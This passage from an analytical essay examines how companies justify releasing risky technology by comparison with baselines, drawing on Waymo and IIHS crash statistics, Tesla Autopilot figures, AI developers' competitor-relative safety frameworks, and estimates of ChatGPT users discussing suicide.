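| Baseline | Deaths a year | With the release (80 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 90 | 10 fewer |
| Average human drives the same miles | 120 | 40 fewer |
| Careful and competent human drives the same miles | 50 | 30 more |
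| Same system with the cyclist fault fixed | 60 | 20 more |
| Rival runs the service | 100 | 20 fewer |

The company could advertise that its cars save 40 lives a year compared with human drivers, but the service saves only 10, because some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a safer bus or train. If all the passengers together would have covered only 6 billion miles by car, 80 people would have died without the service, and launching it would have saved nobody on balance.

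An average of human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Koopman and Widen point out that regulators could leave drunk drivers out of the baseline as a matter of policy, and British law goes further by setting a "careful and competent" standard. The difference also matters to individuals, because switching to a driverless taxi makes the roads safer if the person would have driven drunk but more dangerous if they are a careful driver.

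The fourth row is the main problem for premise 4. The release saves ten lives on balance compared with no release, but 20 people a year die because of a fault that the company could fix. The lives saved are a reason to have a taxi service, but not a reason to leave the fault in it.

That doesn't always mean the company should wait. If fixing the fault takes a year, holding the service back means 90 deaths in that year instead of 80, so launching at once and finishing the repair on the same schedule would save more lives. But the company may work on the fault more slowly once the taxis are earning money. It may also be able to keep them off streets with many cyclists until the fault is fixed, and a fair comparison has to include that restricted service as well as launching everywhere and not launching at all.

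The rival is the easiest baseline to misuse. Suppose the company's cars would kill 95 people a year, five more than would die if nobody ran a driverless service but five fewer than the rival's cars would kill. By comparing itself with the rival, the company could still claim to have saved five lives.

### When better brakes hide worse driving

A new automated car can also have a better safety record than the average human driver for reasons unrelated to its software. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated vehicle with the latest safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in fair weather. They compare it with an average human driver who has a 12-year-old car and also drives on dangerous secondary roads, at twilight and in snow. The new vehicle could look much safer even if its computer drove badly.

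Their earlier example of cars that are safer only because of automatic emergency braking is one version of this problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a fleet of older cars is involved in 100 deaths a year. Adding the braking, with people still driving, would reduce that to 81, and turning on the computer driver would then raise it to 90. The maker can truthfully say its automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the old fleet, although the automation raised deaths by 11% compared with the same cars driven by people.

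Something like this may already have happened. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated, after adjustment, that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Cars with the feature on still looked much safer than the American fleet, which on average lacked comparable safety equipment. Readers could make the same mistake with Tesla's Autopilot figures. Even without Autopilot, Tesla's drivers travelled more than twice as far between reported crashes as the average American driver, so Autopilot can't explain that part of the gap.

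A maker might reply that people buy the car for its automation and get the better brakes only because they come with it. If nobody would buy the brakes alone, the whole package could still save lives. To show this, the maker would need evidence about what its customers would otherwise have bought. The reply also doesn't apply to an owner deciding whether to switch the automation on, who needs to know about the rise from 81 to 90.

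### Releasing early to learn faster

Developers often compare releasing a system now with releasing it later. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, argued for speed by asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes his remarks.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tried to answer that question in 2017. Their report *The Enemy of Good* compares selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that they ran their model on 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars would be introduced, adopted and improved.

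Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly every short-term scenario. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

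These results depend on the assumption that automated cars improve faster once they are on the road. A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose human drivers kill 32,000 people a year and automated cars do half of all driving as soon as they go on sale. If the company releases the cars early, they are 10% safer than human drivers for five years and 90% safer after that. If it waits, it needs ten years to make them 90% safer, because it lacks experience on the road.

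Waiting then means 80,000 more deaths. Of these, 8,000 occur in the first five years, when the early cars would have been slightly safer than human drivers. The other 72,000 occur in the next five, when the early cars would have become very safe. If the company could have learned just as quickly from simulations and closed tracks, waiting would have meant only the first 8,000 additional deaths.

The objection about risk transfer from present to future road users doesn't directly apply to the early release that Kalra and Groves modelled, because those cars are already safer than the average driver. But the reasoning behind that release can also justify releasing cars that are more dangerous. If the early cars in the simple calculation were 10% worse than human drivers, they would cause 8,000 extra deaths in the first five years, and faster learning would still save 72,000 people in the next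 five. Judged only by total deaths, a company should release the cars even if it thought the faster learning had only a one-in-five chance of happening.

The 8,000 would have good reason to object. Koopman and Widen also ask how much we should discount the later benefit for the delay and for the chance that it never arrives. A company that releases cars because of a predicted 10% advantage is asking present road users to bear the risk that the prediction is wrong. That risk could be worth taking, but the company should watch for signs of error and be ready to withdraw the cars.

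### When similar models already exist

General-purpose AI models, such as those that run chatbots, have no crash rate to compare with a human driver's. Their developers' safety policies deal mostly with catastrophes that have not happened, such as a terrorist using a model to help build a biological weapon. The total risk of such an event is very hard to estimate, so developers often ask how much a model adds to it, which is called the marginal risk.

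The case for releasing an AI system also needs a baseline. A developer could compare its model with a world without AI, with the tools available in some past year, or with its own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers also use their competitors' models as a baseline. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this comparison, openly or by implication.

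OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

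Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate protections. By May 2025 the company allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to pass a danger threshold, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

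The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the company must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

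Anthropic also promises to delay models capable of automating AI research in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it makes no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when comparing itself with competitors would let it relax its own precautions the most.

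Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust the security it recommends for a model if that model's capabilities aren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework goes further and makes the comparison part of its critical threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models released in the same week could both stay below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one alone. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test.

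The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow some of these comparisons. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped lead the drafting of the code, think it lets a developer compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to secure it against theft. This makes some sense, because thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a developer may make the same comparison for safety measures, such as stopping a model from helping with a weapon.

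### Whether the total risk stays the same

Lowering safeguards to match a competitor leaves total risk unchanged only if the developer knows how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work. This is hard to know, because companies keep some of that information secret and struggle to assess even their own models.

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three more conditions. Criminals would have to know that the less protected model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. If a would-be attacker has heard only of a famous product, weakening its safeguards could still do harm, even when a little-known rival's safeguards are already weak.

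The argument is weaker still for accidents. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million and has 10 million users, so that ten people die. If a company with 100 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, about 100 of its users will die, regardless of the rival's ten deaths. The company could call its added harm small only if most of its users would otherwise have gone to the rival.

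Risks from models that escape human control can also add up, even if each developer could describe its own risk as small. If each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten.

### When every developer compares itself with the others

Suppose two companies could run the taxi service described above. The first company's cars would kill 95 people a year and the second's would kill 100, while 90 people would die if neither launched. The first company can say that if it withdrew, its rival would take its passengers and more people would die. The rival can say that its own withdrawal would save at most five people. Both statements may be true, but the companies could prevent more deaths by both staying out than either could by withdrawing alone, and each overlooks this when it compares itself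 only with the other.

Anthropic describes its policy as a response to this kind of collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against stopping alone. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis relative to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. If the other developers continue for the same reason, they could all avoid the risks by agreeing to stop.

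Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could slip. One company might abandon its safeguards and give the others a reason to follow. Or each might accept a slightly higher risk than the last, without anyone noticing the total increase. If ten companies in turn each accepted 5% more risk than the one before, the tenth would accept 63% more than the starting level.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this somewhat. Two companies that both kept the promise couldn't keep undercutting each other, because they can't both be the stricter one. But if a third company made no such promise, both could still lower their protections almost to its level.

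This is an unusual way to regulate danger. Williams and colleagues think no aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They mention an opposite principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Under that rule, a competitor can raise the standard for everyone by being safer but can't lower it by being more dangerous.

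They also compare the developers to the owners of asbestos mines. A worker has spent time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even if that owner's mine had been safe. On the counterfactual account, no single owner harmed the worker, which is hard to believe. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

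Developers could avoid much of the problem by using a baseline that their competitors can't move. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, compares the help a model gives a novice in making a known biological or chemical weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, so other companies' later releases don't affect the baseline. But a developer may then have to keep up costly safeguards on a model even when criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. Common rules for all developers would deal with that, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want them. Anthropic would like third parties to judge every leading developer's case for safety, and OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

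## What the driverless car data show

The best evidence for premise 1, that total harm is lower with a release than without it, comes from driverless taxis. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes how many miles they travel, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes and compare it with the rate for human drivers.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported Waymo's September 2026 figures, which cover 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. By that estimate, human drivers would have been in about 1,026 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars were in about 185. The first two rows below are calculated this way, and the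 others are Waymo's own counts.

| Crashes | Expected with average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
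| Injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo also says its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver" (quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). That fits the figures for serious injuries and for pedestrians, but for injuries of any kind the taxis are about five and a half times safer.

These are crashes that Waymo's cars were in, whoever was at fault. On November 16, 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so a collision like this adds two to its total even though neither Waymo was at fault. Subtracting such cases would be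 unfair, though, because the human figure also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo can count its own crashes, but it has to estimate how many human drivers would have had. Its method follows a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. There are four main steps:

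1. Take police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed car for every 100 miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second rate is the fair comparison.
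3. Raise the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every crash in which anyone says they were hurt.
4. Weight the result towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas.

This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, against 0.67 for Waymo.

The third step multiplies the human rate by almost 1.5. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. But the main finding doesn't depend on this step, because Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the reduction there is also 82%.

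Waymo's cars are also newer than the average human driver's, so better brakes might explain some of the benefit. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, although the study counted only two injury claims against Waymo.

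### An independent count

Waymo produced or helped to produce all of these figures. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

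They handled unreported crashes differently. They read the reports that companies must send to the federal road safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, rather than estimating how many crashes people don't report. They then compared the crashes that passed this test with police records for human drivers.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
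|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than the human drivers did, which could distort the total. Applying each area's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the distortion is small. Crashes with injuries were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

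The Austin result attracted attention it doesn't deserve. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than human drivers' and notes that the sample was small, while Lewinsky put the result in the headline of *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo had two crashes in about 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than theirs. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

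The San Francisco results are more puzzling. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its best result for any city, but Teoh and colleagues found the weakest results there of the three areas with much data. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The two human benchmarks also differ. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it uses, while the institute's figure for the San Francisco area is 1.27.

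Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this difference, since Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6 without it. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the institute's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo's approach is better suited to what its cars do, but it involves more modelling. A severe test is to compare Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the institute's 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, even though it includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police.

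### Minor crashes, empty cars and extra traffic

The institute's overall result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers left out. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Most of the 308 excluded crashes were probably trivial, but deciding which to exclude took judgment. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report nevertheless showed some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

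The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify descriptions from every company that files them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way from the company's description. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same descriptions. This matters most for claims about who caused a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, so that figure deserves less confidence than the crash rate.

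Rear-end crashes offer a partial check, because the points of contact show who hit whom. Jang used those instead of the descriptions and found that automated cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers do both equally often. This suggests that many of the 88 injury crashes in Waymo's largest remaining category began with another driver running into a Waymo. Frequent sudden braking by the automated cars could also produce this pattern, though Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving.

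About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty, so they had no passenger to injure. Jang found injuries in 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car, 14% of those with an empty one and 66% of human crashes. By that estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between Waymo and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount, which is good evidence that empty cars explain only a modest part of the overall reduction.

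Empty cars matter when we ask what would happen without the service. Suppose half of Waymo's miles were empty trips between customers. Each mile with a passenger would then require two miles of driving, and the injury rate per passenger mile would be 1.34. This is twice the rate Waymo publishes but still 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile. At Waymo's published rates, injury crashes would increase only if it drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced. That margin shrinks if the taxis also replace bus journeys and walks.

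### Why deaths are harder to compare

Injury crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but deaths are not. At Koopman and Widen's national rate of one death per 74 million miles, we would expect about 3.7 deaths in 271 million miles. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution. When λ deaths are expected, the chance of none is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ).

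The national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways, fast rural roads and snow, while Waymo's figures cover city streets in places with little snow and many pedestrians. It also counts people killed per mile, while Waymo counts its cars in crashes. The institute's data allow a closer comparison because they show that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in its four urban areas, or one every 45 million miles.

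| Human benchmark | Expected in 271 million miles | Chance of none | Chance of one or none | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, whole country | 3.7 | 2.5% | 12% | 29% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, four urban areas without freeways | 6.0 | 0.3% | 2% | 6% |

The actual number of deaths is at least one. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour ran into a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed Mikhael Romanenko, who was 27. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, the Waymo was waiting at a red light. A safer driver in the Waymo's place probably couldn't have prevented the death, but the human benchmark includes similar crashes, so this one has to count too. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that in August 2026 another vehicle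 hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a Waymo and died. That death isn't in the count because the 271 million miles were driven earlier and don't include Dallas.

If Romanenko's was the only death in those miles, the urban benchmark would give fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than average drivers, and the national one would give weak evidence. Because the number of deaths is so small, a second would considerably weaken both. The urban benchmark isn't ideal either, because it probably includes some deaths on faster roads that Waymo's cars rarely used. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

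Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. There were also only about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes have many of the same causes, so a large fall in the first makes a fall in the second likely.

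### What an average can hide

Waymo's total combines data from every version of its software, which gives a larger sample but can hide a bad update. If one version doubled the injury rate and ran for 10 million miles before anyone noticed, it would cause about seven extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would shrink by less than one percentage point.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers what this means for an insurer setting next year's price. Human drivers change slowly as a group, but each software release can change the risk overnight. When a city has little data, insurers combine its own record with the average for all cities. Jang's model, using 116 million Waymo miles, gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. An insurer would have even less data for a new city, or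 for one version of the software in one neighbourhood.

Cars that share software also share its faults. In May 2026, Waymo told the federal regulator that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Identical cars may all drive into a flood, whereas human drivers would each decide separately. The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent, so it is of little use for estimating the risk of a rare event that could involve many cars on the same day. Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car at once, and all the affected cars had an interim fix by the time of the report.

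Waymo also controls much of the evidence. It must report its crashes, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS says other companies don't publish theirs, so their crash rates are impossible to know. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the institute's sample that were serious enough to report, but without its mileage nobody can say whether that was a lot. Cruise shut down its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the regulator found that the company had failed to report the crash fully. A company with poor results has little reason to publish its mileage, so we shouldn't assume the others are as safe as Waymo.

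### Would a human have hit the child harder?

Companies also make counterfactual safety claims about single crashes. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the street from between two vehicles in a queue. An empty Waymo traveling in the opposite direction to the queue at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports these facts as preliminary findings. The federal investigators had not yet determined the cause of the crash.

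Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit her. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if the model is right, a human-driven car of the same weight would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

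The model behind this claim estimates when a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would react. It can support the narrow conclusion that Waymo's car braked sooner than an attentive person would have from the same place and speed, with the same warning. This advantage is real, and it is believable because a computer needs less time to react.

But the comparison takes the car's speed as given. The Waymo was passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. Its speed was legal, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

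A rough calculation suggests that a small difference in approach speed can matter as much as a faster reaction. It assumes that the human driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared. To hit the girl at 14 miles an hour after approaching at 17, the driver must have been about 8.8 metres away when she appeared. From the same distance, a driver approaching at 15 miles an hour would have hit her at about 8, and one approaching at 12 would have stopped a metre and a half short. A slower car would also have reached that spot at a different moment, which this calculation does not include.

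Waymo has since introduced Reference Driver, a model that covers more of what drivers do. Waymo (2026) says it can show how a competent person anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a dangerous position. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver predicts several ways the next few seconds could go and makes a new plan when events differ too much from its predictions.

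The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third, a car turning into the driver's path. All three involved other vehicles, so these tests don't establish how a careful person would drive past a school with children climbing out of cars.

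Even a perfect model of one crash would be weak evidence about total harm. Waymo chose to publicise a case in which its car seemed to do better than a human. To support premise 1, a company would have to run the same model on every serious crash, including those in which a human would have done better, and count the crashes that happened only because its cars were there.

### Tesla's comparisons

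Tesla's published figures make Autopilot look about three and a half times safer than other Tesla driving, but they are much weaker evidence than Waymo's figures because the miles with and without Autopilot were driven on different roads.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, Tesla will report one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot. If only 30% of the other miles are on highways, it will report one per 1.3 million miles without Autopilot. Driving with Autopilot would then look 2.4 times safer. Waymo's benchmark avoids most of this problem by comparing driving on similar streets in the same cities.

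The two companies also measure different things. In a Waymo with no one at the wheel, the software does the driving, though it sometimes requests advice from a remote worker. Autopilot's results depend on both the system and the driver. The driver may prevent a crash that the system would have caused, or may stop paying attention because the system usually works. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Waymo's results therefore can't substitute for the missing evidence about Autopilot, even though people often call both self-driving.

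### Which harms have fallen

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, on the city streets where they have driven most, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers, including crashes that cause serious injury. The percentage depends on the benchmark, but two quite different methods both show a large reduction, and it holds under unfavourable assumptions. The cars probably reduce deaths too, though the numbers are still too small to estimate by how much. It is less certain whether they are safer than careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

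Waymo's figures also show that injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as overall, so there is no sign that passengers are gaining safety at the expense of people outside the cars. The institute's study found only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to confirm this for them. Neither source gives separate figures for children or wheelchair users, whose risk could rise without much effect on the totals.

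The evidence is much stronger for keeping these taxis in Phoenix than for sending them somewhere new. The published comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities they cover gets much snow. Before the first winter in a snowy city, Waymo would have to rely on simulations and test drives, and premise 1 would again be mostly a prediction.

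## Chatbots and people in crisis

Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because there are counts of miles and crashes for both. But there is no public count of chatbot users who die by suicide, and nobody knows how many of them would have died without a chatbot. There is therefore almost no direct evidence here for or against premise 1, that total harm is lower with the release than without it.

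### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

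To make the estimate, OpenAI defined worrying conversations, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, and used a detection system to search real conversations for matches. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. Worrying conversations are so rare that a small difference in method changes the figure a lot, and a detector that catches most of them will also flag some conversations by mistake.

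Suppose 0.1% of users discuss suicidal plans. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users will flag 0.15% of all users. Of the 1.2 million people flagged, about 480,000 would not have discussed such plans, and the detector would miss 80,000 who had. These error rates are invented, but even errors too small to worry most people can distort a count of something this rare.

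The estimate also doesn't cover what happened to these people afterwards. Far more people think about suicide than die by it. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, 2025) cites a 2023 national survey in which 20% of American high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide and just under 10% had attempted it. So the 1.2 million figure measures how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or harm someone at risk.

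OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored 91% of the updated model's answers as meeting the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would not give a reliable estimate of how many ChatGPT mishandles each week. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who rated answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

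### Altman's 1,500 people a week

In an online interview in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different estimate, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide, "assuming this is right". He reasoned that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025).

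The first number is a little high. *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year. That is roughly 13,800 a week, and a tenth of that is about 1,400.

The calculation also assumes that people who die by suicide are as likely to use ChatGPT as anyone else. They could be more likely to use it if distress leads people to chatbots, or less likely if many of them are old or have no internet access. Altman's remark that these people "probably talked about it" is another assumption. If they raised the subject no more often than other users, only about two of the 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The true number is surely much higher, but we can't tell from the calculation whether it is 200 or 1,200.

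Even if all the assumptions are right, Altman's figure of 1,500 is neither the number of deaths ChatGPT causes nor the number it could prevent but doesn't. Each row of this table, with invented numbers, fits his figure equally well.

| Effect of ChatGPT | Users who would die without it | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Users who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| More harm than benefit | 1,400 | 100 | 200 | 1,500 |
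| More benefit than harm | 1,900 | 500 | 100 | 1,500 |

Altman's method gives 1,500 in every row because it multiplies the number of deaths that happened by the share of people who use the product. Premise 1 is true only in the last row. Nearly all of the 1.2 million would have survived the week anyway, so we can't divide 1,500 by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT saves all but one person in 800.

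Altman concluded from the figure only that "we probably didn't save their lives" and that ChatGPT could perhaps have given better advice or been more proactive. Earlier in the interview, he had said that hearing about "all the lives that were saved" was one of the most gratifying parts of the job, but he gave no estimate of how many there were.

### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), by Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, collects several accounts from people who say ChatGPT helped them. One woman told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. Another, a software engineer who had confided in nobody else, showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It answered her reasons for dying one by one, drawing on their earlier conversations. Freedenthal has herself spoken to more than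 one person who says ChatGPT helped them, and she believes them.

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot with some features drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. Thirty of them said that Replika had helped them avoid suicide. Freedenthal describes what appears to be the same study and adds that the participants brought up suicide without being asked about it, which makes their reports harder to dismiss as prompted.

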